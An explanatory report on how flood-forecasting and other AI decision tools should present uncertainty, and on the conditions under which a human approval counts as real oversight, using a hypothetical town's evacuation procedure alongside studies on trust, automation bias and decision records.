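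Good calibration on average can hide errors in particular conditions. Suppose the tool forecasts a 10% chance of flooding equally often in summer storms and winter rain. If floods follow 18% of the summer forecasts and 2% of the winter ones, the tool looks perfectly calibrated over the year. A well-calibrated tool may also not be useful. Software that gave every emergency caller a 2% chance of cardiac arrest would be perfectly calibrated at the first dispatch centre, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which caller to send an ambulance to first. A developer should therefore report both how well the tool is calibrated and how well it separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

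### Numbers, ranges and words

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. In van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

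Average trust in the number was 4.52 when the report didn't mention uncertainty, 4.31 when it gave the range and 3.51 when it expressed the uncertainty in a sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not. Across four experiments combined, the sentence lowered trust in the number by about 0.55 standard deviations and the range by about 0.15.

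They then tested the idea on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but it had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people and similarly found that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

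Averages like these can hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes earlier studies in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

The format also mattered. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, a range next to a central figure left trust almost unchanged, but a range alone reduced it. The word "estimated" had no effect, and people didn't seem to notice that it implied any uncertainty. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Without context, readers apparently can't tell whether a range is wide. Eddisford can supply that context by showing whether the whole range is above the evacuation threshold.

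These experiments used published statistics, and participants didn't have to act on them. They show that giving a range reduces trust only slightly, but not whether it improves decisions.

People also disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, readers in 24 countries tended to interpret such phrases in the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the official definitions. Their interpretations improved when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. A duty officer who tells the mayor that a flood is "unlikely" could mean 3% or 30%, and in Eddisford those probabilities warrant opposite decisions.

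### Probabilities, advice or both

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether probabilities improve decisions. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the road-salting experiments in detail. In the first, 304 people, mostly students, ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

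Everyone saw a forecast temperature. One group saw only that, a second also saw a probability of freezing, and a third saw that probability expressed as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group got a computer's advice on whether to salt, and this advice always followed the 17% rule.

LeClerc compared each group's choices with the best possible choices. Among people who saw the more accurate forecasts first, those given only a temperature did $330 a night worse than the best possible choices. The shortfall was $293 with advice, $223 with a probability and $205 with a frequency. People given probabilities or frequencies also trusted the forecasts more than those given only a temperature.

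But showing probabilities reduced needless salting and increased failures to salt when it was warranted. When the chance of freezing was just below the threshold, people who saw a probability salted on 10% of nights, compared with 30% for those who saw only a temperature. When it was just above the threshold, between 17% and 23%, they failed to salt on 65% of nights, compared with 51%. A 20% chance probably sounded too small to act on. Those who described using a probability cutoff put it at about 31% on average. Of the 155 people who saw probabilities or frequencies, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

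This is a serious warning for Eddisford, whose threshold is even lower. A mayor who sees "12%" with no advice may well take no action. Advice alone doesn't solve the problem either. In a second experiment, with 169 people, LeClerc explained the reasoning behind the advice, using mathematics in one version and a comparison to tossing a coin in another. Neither explanation significantly improved people's decisions or their trust.

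A third experiment, with 178 people, combined the advice with a probability or a frequency. Compared with people given only a temperature, those also given a probability did better by $87 a night, and those given a frequency by $67. They still failed to salt on more than half the nights just above the threshold, about as often as people without the extra information. None of the experiments showed the probability beside the break-even figure. A message such as "12%, above the city's 10% threshold" might help the mayor see that 12% is high, and the city can test this in its yearly exercise.

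LeClerc also found that people who saw the less accurate forecasts first later trusted the good forecasts less than people who had seen good forecasts from the beginning (2.36 compared with 2.86 on a five-point scale). After starting with the less accurate forecasts, people no longer gained a clear advantage from seeing a probability. This gives agencies another reason to run a silent trial before staff see a tool's output.

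### False alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms even when the forecasts are excellent. In LeClerc's first experiment, the computer recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, and no frost followed on 25 of those 42. On average, people followed its advice for only three nights before abandoning it.

One possible remedy is to raise the threshold for warnings, so that people get fewer of them and take them more seriously. LeClerc tested this with 388 people and a new penalty of $5,000, which made salting worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The computer advised salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. False alarms fell from 68% of its recommendations to salt at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest.

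Trust rose as false alarms fell, but people followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds. With advice alone, their choices cost an expected $1,050 a night at the 20% threshold and $1,033 at 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold lowered the cost to $991, compared with a best possible cost of $920.

This is a reason for Eddisford to keep the 10% threshold and show people the probability. A higher threshold would protect the city's reputation by causing fewer false alarms, but it would also leave people in their homes on some dangerous nights.

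Evacuating a city once in several years is very different from playing a game with a decision every few seconds, and a night on a gym floor is a greater loss than a few imaginary dollars. Evidence from real disasters is mixed. LeClerc cites research on American hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again, and other work suggesting that people tolerate false alarms better when they know the cause. After a false alarm, Eddisford should therefore publish a short account within a few days, saying that the chance of a flood was 15%, that the heaviest rain fell in the next valley, and that about three in every 20 warnings like this one should be followed by a flood. Ideally, it should explain the last point before the flood season.

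### Hedging by language models

Language models usually express uncertainty in words, if they express it at all. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* reports that, in one test, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 answers per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large for two phrases that a model might use interchangeably.

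Hedging can help people reject wrong answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. The gain seemed to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

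In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' normal explanations and overestimated how often the answers were right. In the second set, with 179 people, the researchers changed the wording and length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be right. The models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiments were mainly about how people read, which has probably changed less.

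If Eddisford uses a language model to summarise forecasts for the mayor, the model should copy the probability, range and threshold exactly instead of describing the risk in its own words. Ordinary software should check that the numbers match the forecast before anyone sees the summary.

### Measuring over-trust and under-trust separately

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online volunteers or news readers. SAPEA calls the evidence on how analysts, incident managers and field teams take up AI relatively sparse. It points to medical research in which people with less relevant experience agreed with an AI system faster and more often than experienced practitioners did. Results from students may therefore not apply to a duty officer with 20 years in the job, so an agency needs to test how its own staff respond.

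Asking users how much they trust the tool isn't enough to detect over-trust or under-trust. In LeClerc's false-alarm experiment, people at the highest threshold reported the most trust but followed the advice least. A trust rating also doesn't measure whether the trust was deserved.

Counting how often staff follow the tool is better, but it doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose two control rooms see the same 100 past cases, in which the tool recommends one of two actions. It is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

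| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool when it was right (80 cases) | 80 | 64 |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong (20 cases) | 20 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Over-trust: share of wrong outputs followed | 100% | 20% |
| Under-trust: share of right outputs rejected | 0% | 20% |

Both rooms make 80 correct decisions, but they need different help. Room A should practise spotting the tool's errors. Room B already catches most of them, and more warnings about the tool's faults could make it reject even more good advice.

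To calculate both rates, an agency has to include enough cases in which the tool is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* describes an experiment in which each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. Different groups saw uncertainty marked on single words, on steps in the reasoning, on the whole answer or not at all. Participants could also open links or search the web, so the researchers could observe whether they checked an answer as well as whether they accepted it. A control room could record checks by noting when an officer phones a gauge technician.

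Making half the outputs wrong is convenient for an experiment but unrealistic for a working tool. Officers who see an error every few minutes will probably be more watchful than on a normal shift, so such an exercise may underestimate over-trust.

Agreement with the tool doesn't prove trust, because the officer may have reached the same conclusion alone. Eddisford can ask officers to write down their own judgement first, then show them the tool's output and let them change their minds. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one is clear evidence of over-trust, and keeping a wrong answer when the tool is right suggests under-trust. LeClerc addressed this problem by comparing people who received advice with people who didn't.

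Probabilities need a different test, since a 15% forecast isn't wrong just because no flood follows. The city can check whether officers recommended action above the threshold and held back below it, as LeClerc did with the salt. It should use forecasts whose calibration someone has already checked. Otherwise it can't tell an officer who sensibly doubts a bad forecast from one who distrusts a good one.

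### Does stating uncertainty delay action?

Van der Bles and colleagues quote Osman and colleagues, who argued that the push for more transparency about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites some supporting studies, in which giving patients a range for a health risk reduced their understanding, their satisfaction with the decision or the credibility of the person informing them, but it describes the evidence as mixed. The choice some people made to leave icy roads unsalted at a 20% risk also supports the objection. In a flood, a mayor who hears "15%" may wait for a better number until the road out is under water.

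An uncertain number can still support a clear decision. *Broad Medical Uncertainty* gives the example of a patient who learns that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of easing chronic pain, and is quite sure about wanting it. In Eddisford, a forecast of 12–20% is entirely above the threshold, so the range is no reason to wait. A forecast of 7–14% could justify a phone call to find out how wet the ground is, if there is time. The message should make clear which situation the mayor is in and give the latest time at which an evacuation can still succeed.

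The objection is strongest when people have only seconds to act. An earthquake warning should leave out the probability and tell them to take cover. The agency can explain beforehand how often such warnings are false.

Leaving out uncertainty has its own risks. If officials present a 15% chance of disaster as a certainty, residents will feel deceived after most evacuations. The false reassurance in L'Aquila shows the danger of being too certain that no disaster will come.

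Caveats can also serve the sender more than the reader. A developer that prints "AI can make mistakes" on every screen may hope to point to it after an accident. But a warning that appears every night can't help the mayor tell a good forecast from a bad one, and she will soon stop reading it. A useful caveat appears only when something is wrong and explains the problem and what to do about it, such as "Gauge 3 has sent no data since 00:40. Phone the lock-keeper for a reading." A supplier that knows about a specific weakness but says only that mistakes are possible should not be treated as having given a warning.

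Eddisford can limit the caveats in each message to those that would change the probability, the recommended action or the need for a check. Caveats that are equally true every night belong in the manual and the training.

### A poor message and its rewrite

Even a correct warning can fail if it is vague. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a simulation in which only 42% of people who received the text "Flood risk in your area" took the recommended action within 20 minutes. Many of the others ignored the message, didn't know whether it applied to them or waited for confirmation. Lim was testing his own alternative system and gives few details of the simulation, so the exact figure may not be reliable.

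Suppose Eddisford's tool sends the mayor this message at ten past two in the morning:

> Flood risk in your area. AI confidence: 85%. Forecasts may be inaccurate. Please remain alert.

The model puts the chance of a flood at 15%. The 85% in the message is its confidence that the embankment will hold, but she will probably read it as the chance of a flood. The message also doesn't tell her which streets are at risk, when the water might arrive or what to do.

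A better version would give her a deadline. If the river could top the embankment from 12:00, the underpass on the only road out could flood from 10:00. An evacuation takes six hours, so it has to start by 04:00.

> **Recommendation at 02:10: evacuate the low ground, starting by 04:00.** The chance that the river tops the embankment this afternoon is 15%. Depending on how wet the ground is upstream, it could be 12–20%, all of which is above the city's 10% threshold. The forecast uses readings from 02:00, but one of the four upstream gauges has sent no data since 00:40. The expected peak is 5.8 metres, and the forecast has been tested up to 6.2 metres with three working gauges. The next forecast, at 03:00, could change this recommendation. If it puts the chance below 10%, call the hydrologist before cancelling. Do not use this forecast if a second gauge stops sending data or the river is more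 than a metre from the forecast level. Do not use it to decide where to send boats. To question or overrule the recommendation, call the duty hydrologist, then the head of civil protection.

If the mayor gives the order, residents need a shorter message, in every language that people on the low ground commonly speak:

> **Eddisford Civil Protection, 02:25. Leave the low ground now.** This applies to every street between the river and Mill Road. Free buses are leaving from the primary school. There is about a 15% chance that the river will flood these streets this afternoon. We are asking you to leave now because the only road out could be under water from 10:00. If you need help to leave, call the city's emergency line. The next update is at 03:15.

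## Making and recording the decision

After reading the 02:10 message, the mayor of Eddisford can say "go ahead" in two seconds. The order will look the same whether she weighed the evidence or simply agreed because the screen displayed "evacuate". Whether she really made the decision depends on what she knew and whether she could realistically have refused. The city has to arrange beforehand for her to have the information and a realistic chance to refuse, and it has to record enough on the night for someone else to check the decision.

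### When an approval is a real decision

In the debate over autonomous weapons, *meaningful human control* became the common name for the principle that people, not software, should stay in control of decisions to use force and answer for them. Governments found the phrase easier to support than to define. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define it in a way that engineers could design for. The paper argues that a human presence isn't enough, since someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on controls very little. It proposes two conditions, which apply to the software together with the people and procedures around it.

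*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so its behaviour would change if the facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. The software was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

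Eddisford's tool has a similar weakness. It predicts when the river will top the embankment, but not when the underpass on the way out will flood. Even with a perfect forecast, the mayor could give the order too late, so the message needs a separate deadline.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver can't steer properly when he crashes, but he could have decided not to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check, he may be responsible when the systems later stop him from doing it. If the designers made the check impossible, they are responsible instead.

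This definition doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track when the council and the low-ground residents disagree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue a bad goal. Tracing also needs only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so a well-informed designer in another country could satisfy it even if the duty officer in Eddisford doesn't understand what the screen means. The city therefore needs a separate test for the person who approves.

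### Four conditions for the person who approves

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer such a test. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this only under four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the procedure ignores. If the buses leave at 02:15 whatever the mayor says, her approval is a formality.
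- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the risk, the system and the likely effects of stepping in. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a monitoring job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A mayor who is mainly worried about a false alarm three weeks before an election doesn't fully meet this condition.

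Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An agency that denies its staff time or information therefore can't consistently claim they are fully responsible for what they approve, and if it blames them anyway, it makes them a moral crumple zone.

All four are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough, so Eddisford has to set its own minimum. For example, it could count an approval only if the mayor has had ten minutes to consider it, has been told the probability and what data is missing, and has a tested way to call back the buses.

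The conditions also affect each other. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to designing oversight jobs and recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy, partly to hold people's attention. Conflicting duties can undermine even a well-designed job. For example, a dispatcher whose manager judges her on response times has a reason not to pause and question the software's ranking.

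### Green's objection to oversight rules

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms and found that many relied on human oversight. He argued that there was little evidence people could provide the oversight these policies required. Sterz and colleagues summarise his concern that oversight can legitimise imperfect systems. For example, an agency might buy a tool that it knows makes serious mistakes, add an approval button and call the result safe. Drawing on Green, Longo adds that oversight rules may encourage rubber-stamping and move responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

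Agencies often buy these systems because they expect them to produce better assessments than their staff, yet they rely on the same staff to catch the systems' mistakes.

Experiments give Green some support. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, particularly when making decisions. For example, suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects five of its ten errors but wrongly overrules it in eight other cases. Together they get 87 right, three fewer than the tool alone. If more time and better information let the reviewer correct seven errors and wrongly overrule the tool only twice, the total rises to 95.

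Defenders of oversight can reply that the second reviewer shows what happens when people have time, information and authority. Sterz and colleagues cite cases where operators spotted automated errors, and training that improves this skill by deliberately exposing people to errors. But they describe the overall evidence as mixed.

Green and his critics both think that oversight depends on conditions, but they disagree about who has to prove that the conditions hold. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a government relies on them to do so. This seems right for a tool that affects lives. Eddisford can get the evidence by comparing results on past cases with and without a reviewer. If the reviewer makes the results worse and more training doesn't help, the city should drop the approval step and admit that it is deciding by rule.

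Another reason to involve an official, besides accuracy, is that voters gave the mayor, not the tool, the authority to put 5,000 people on buses. But this doesn't require the mayor to approve each case, because elected officials could set the rule in advance.

### The Patriot shootdowns and the opposite mistake

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed, because it left software errors largely unchallenged.

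The crews had causal power because they could have held fire, but they didn't know that the target was friendly, and telling them to be more careful would have done little to change that. Much of the responsibility lies with whoever made the automated settings the normal practice, because they had far more time to consider what would happen when the software was wrong.

More human doubt about a system's output doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. A rule telling crews to trust their instincts over the machine might have helped in Iraq, but it would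 not have prevented this error.

### Pressure, experience and the order of steps

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a much simpler version of the same task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they could change their answer after receiving a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing.

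Harder rounds made people three to four percentage points more likely to change their answer. The effect was about the same for human and AI advice, which suggests that people under pressure rely on whatever help they have. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often.

People with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that those who learn more come to understand its limits. If so, an agency that gives its staff a one-hour introduction could make over-trust worse. But few people were at the top of the scale (only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly), and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake,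 because the advice was often right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio.) The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it wasn't (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

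Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education helps, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed only 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attention to testing is harder to explain by skill. It is also the more useful result for an agency, because it suggests that some users will adjust their trust if they know how well a tool has been tested.

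It is reasonable to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, but its rare errors then get through. Sterz and colleagues mention the term "learned carelessness" for this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An agency should therefore expect checking to decline as its tool improves, and occasionally include a known error in training.

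In both aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw any advice. At work, people usually see the software's output first, and it can anchor their judgment. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a "high risk" score and then notices mainly the facts that support it. The experiments may therefore understate how much people defer to software in a real control room.

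Making people think first seems to help. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that did this, for example by making people decide before they could see the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less, and staff who dislike a step will look for ways around it, especially on a busy night. In Eddisford, the hydrologist can make her own estimate as part of her job before she opens the tool. The mayor needs a recommendation quickly and doesn't have to make her own estimate, but she can ask whether the hydrologist's agreed with the recommendation.

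An agency can also change who decides. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person picks if there are several. For some tasks, this method made the combined decisions more accurate. Longo cites experiments on medical triage by van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), which suggest that people stay more engaged and follow ethical rules better when AI advises them or takes over agreed tasks than when it does the triage alone.

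### When 90 seconds is all there is

The Khaleej Times reported that Saif Al Dhaheri, the UAE official who described the 90-second window for missile and drone threats in May 2026, insisted that "people make the call" but also wanted command systems to filter risks and automate low-level responses. It is hard to see how case-by-case review could succeed at that speed when several threats arrive together, though Al Dhaheri did not claim that it fails. If showing the alert and launching an interceptor take 30 of the 90 seconds, and four drones appear at once, the crew has 15 seconds for each. Horowitz and Kahn's volunteers had seven or ten seconds, but they only had to recognise features such as the shape of a wing.

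People can still do something useful in 15 seconds if the question is narrow. In a case the panel discussed, operators delayed an interception because there were civilians below. A crew can check for civilians on a map far more easily than it can work out whether the software has classified a radar track correctly. It makes sense for commanders to decide in advance what kinds of track to engage and under what conditions, and for the crew to check for a specific reason to hold fire.

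Scholars disagree about whether this preserves meaningful human control. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argues commanders can keep enough control by following a proper targeting procedure before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control doesn't have to be close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon, and they don't think current systems can reliably tell civilians from fighters in a chaotic setting.

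### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Floods usually leave more than 90 seconds to decide, but relief money still often arrives after the disaster because officials meet, ask for more data and wait. To avoid this delay, humanitarian agencies can use forecast-based financing, in which a fund and its partners agree beforehand which forecast to use, what level triggers action, how much money to provide and what to spend it on.

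For example, a fund might promise €100 to each of 2,000 families in a valley whenever the three-day forecast gives at least a 50% chance of a severe flood. This trigger would release the money at once, whereas a committee that took two days to approve the payment would leave the families one day to move their animals.

The drawback is that some payments will go out for floods that never happen. If each forecast gives exactly a 50% chance of flooding and is well calibrated, ten payouts will cost €2 million, and about half of that will go to families who stay dry. An auditor who looks at only one dry valley will see waste, so a fair review compares all ten payouts with the losses that early payment prevented.

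Triggers suit actions that do little harm when the forecast is wrong. A family given €100 can still use it in a dry year, while an unnecessary evacuation deprives people of a night's sleep and may endanger hospital patients. Triggers also make it harder for officials to disregard a forecast they doubt. If German districts had agreed on evacuation triggers before July 2021, local officials could not have dismissed the forecasts so easily. But the people who set a trigger can't foresee everything, such as a closed bridge on the only way out.

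An agency can combine a trigger with human judgement. Lim describes Climate RADAR, his system for turning disaster warnings into recommended actions. Its software may act alone only if the uncertainty is low enough, the potential harm is within a set range and a "safety budget" remains. Potential harm is the number of people exposed multiplied by the severity of the hazard. The budget caps the damage from a mistake, for instance by limiting the first messages to 20% of the people at risk during the first two minutes.

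These limits also have drawbacks. Potential harm grows with the number of people exposed, so the largest emergencies are always referred to a person, even if they are also the fastest. In Eddisford, the 20% cap would let the first alert reach 1,000 of the 5,000 low-ground residents while the other 4,000 waited. A two-minute wait matters little when the river will rise over ten hours, but it could matter a great deal in a flash flood. Whoever sets the cap should have to justify it for both slow and flash floods.

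Eddisford's council adopts a simpler combination. Between 10% and 40%, the mayor decides. At 40% or above, with at least three gauges reporting, the evacuation starts after ten minutes unless the mayor or her deputy stops it. If neither answers the phone, the evacuation goes ahead, which it would not have done under the old procedure.

### Answering for a rule that misfires

Once the council has adopted the rule, its members can't say that the software ordered the evacuation, because they had control when they voted, even if they had none at two in the morning. They answer for the 40%, the ten minutes and the requirement for three working gauges. The mayor answers for how she uses her power to stop the evacuation, and the flood engineer answers for the data.

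Suppose the forecast chance of a flood reaches 45% one night, the evacuation buses leave, and an elderly man dies after falling on the steps of one. No flood comes. If the data was sound, this was a false alarm of the kind the council accepted, because floods should follow fewer than half of all 45% forecasts. The council still owes the man's family an explanation, and compensation if the law or a fund provides it, and it should also ask why nobody helped him up the steps.

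The answer changes if a floating tree jammed a gauge and caused a false high reading. The flood engineer then has to explain why nobody planned for a jam, and the developer has to explain why the tool accepted a reading that the other gauges contradicted. The mayor could also share the responsibility if a farmer phoned to tell her that the river was low, but she let the ten minutes run out because people would blame the rule. She would have had both the knowledge and the power to act.

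Officials should change the rule immediately after a misfire if the case revealed a fault, such as the missing check for a jammed gauge. An ordinary false alarm is no reason to raise the trigger. The council should review the trigger on a fixed date, looking at every night on which it fired or nearly fired.

### What to write down

Nobody can apply any of these tests later without a record of what the decision-maker knew. Computer logs usually cover only the software's side of the story. A decision record adds the human side and should fit on one page. This is Eddisford's for the night of the 02:10 message:

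| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Flood tool 4.2; alert threshold 10%, unchanged since March |
| Time of the data | Readings from 02:00; gauge 3 silent since 00:40 |
| Output and uncertainty shown | "Evacuate"; 15%, range 12–20%; exact text of the message attached |
| Time available | Evacuation must start by 04:00; mayor reached at 02:12 |
| Options considered | Evacuate now; wait for the 03:00 forecast; open the shelters and wait |
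| Decision | Mayor ordered the evacuation at 02:20 |
| Reason for following or overriding | Whole range above the threshold; lock-keeper's reading by phone agrees with the forecast; waiting would leave only an hour to spare |
| Objections | Bus manager warned that a third of the drivers had not answered |

The exact text matters because the mayor acted on the message, not the data behind it. If the tool calculated a range but the message left it out, she didn't know the range. The time available helps a reviewer distinguish a careless approval from a rushed one. The options show whether she had a real choice, and a record that lists only "approve" is evidence that she didn't.

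A mayor shouldn't have to fill in a form during a flood. The software can log its version, the times of its data and its output, while the duty officer notes the options and the reason for the choice or records the phone call. People remember their reasons differently once they know the outcome, so someone should record them before then. Anyone may add to the record later, but each addition needs its own timestamp and must leave the original intact.

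It also matters who keeps the record. Wu and colleagues distinguish the power to cause an action from the power over its official account, which includes producing, preserving or suppressing the evidence. If the same office holds both, it can act badly and then alter the record to hide it. Eddisford therefore sends a copy of the record within the hour to the city auditor, where neither the mayor's office nor the supplier controls it.

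A little evidence suggests that staff welcome such records. In the Climate RADAR pilot, municipal employees asked who would be responsible if an AI recommendation was wrong. In response, Lim's team logged each recommendation with its time, model version and data sources. Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5.

That result is weak evidence. In his main results, Lim reports almost the same figure, 4.41, as the trust rating for the whole system in a study with 52 participants. The older tools scored 3.38. The new system also had clearer messages and an easier interface, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the logging. Lim doesn't say how many staff rated it. The pilot covered one municipality for a short time, and he was evaluating his own design. The rating also measures how staff felt, not whether the logs helped anyone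 find an error or settle who was responsible. The three logged items cover only the software's part in a decision, so they couldn't answer the employees' question by themselves.

### Penalties that distort the choice

Having to record a decision can also change it. Many agencies ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the software. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must report an override may accept a bad output if they doubt they can explain their objection well. People may also expect more sympathy if they follow the tool. In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, American laypeople were more sympathetic to doctors who did. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action, so an officer may feel safest doing nothing.

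The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose an officer must follow or override a tool that offers one of two answers, and both kinds of mistake would do the public equal harm. She should override when she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. Now let *a* be the personal penalty for a wrong override, *b* the penalty for wrongly following the tool, and *q* her estimate of the probability that the tool is wrong. Overriding costs her (1 − *q*) × *a* on average, and following costs her *q* × *b*. She protects herself by overriding only when

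*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With equal penalties, the cutoff is 50%, as it should be. If the penalty for wrongly overriding the tool is four times the penalty for wrongly following it, the cutoff rises to 80%. In ten cases where she is 70% sure that the tool is wrong, she will then follow it every time and make about seven mistakes, whereas overriding it would have led to about three. If the agency punishes only wrong overrides, *b* is zero and she will override the tool only if she is certain it is wrong.

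Punishing only wrong acceptance is just as harmful. An agency might do this after a scandal in which staff followed a faulty tool. If an officer is punished four times as heavily for wrongly following the tool as for wrongly overruling it, her cutoff for overruling it falls to a 20% chance that it is wrong, so she will sometimes overrule it even when she thinks it is probably right. A target for the number of overrides has a similar effect. To show a regulator that staff don't rubber-stamp the tool's scores, a manager could require them to change one in ten, but they would soon learn to meet the target by changing scores in harmless cases.

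When one mistake would harm the public more than the other, as in an evacuation, the agency should adjust the cutoff to reflect that harm, not the risk to the officer's career. It can set the cutoff openly, as Eddisford did with its 10% threshold.

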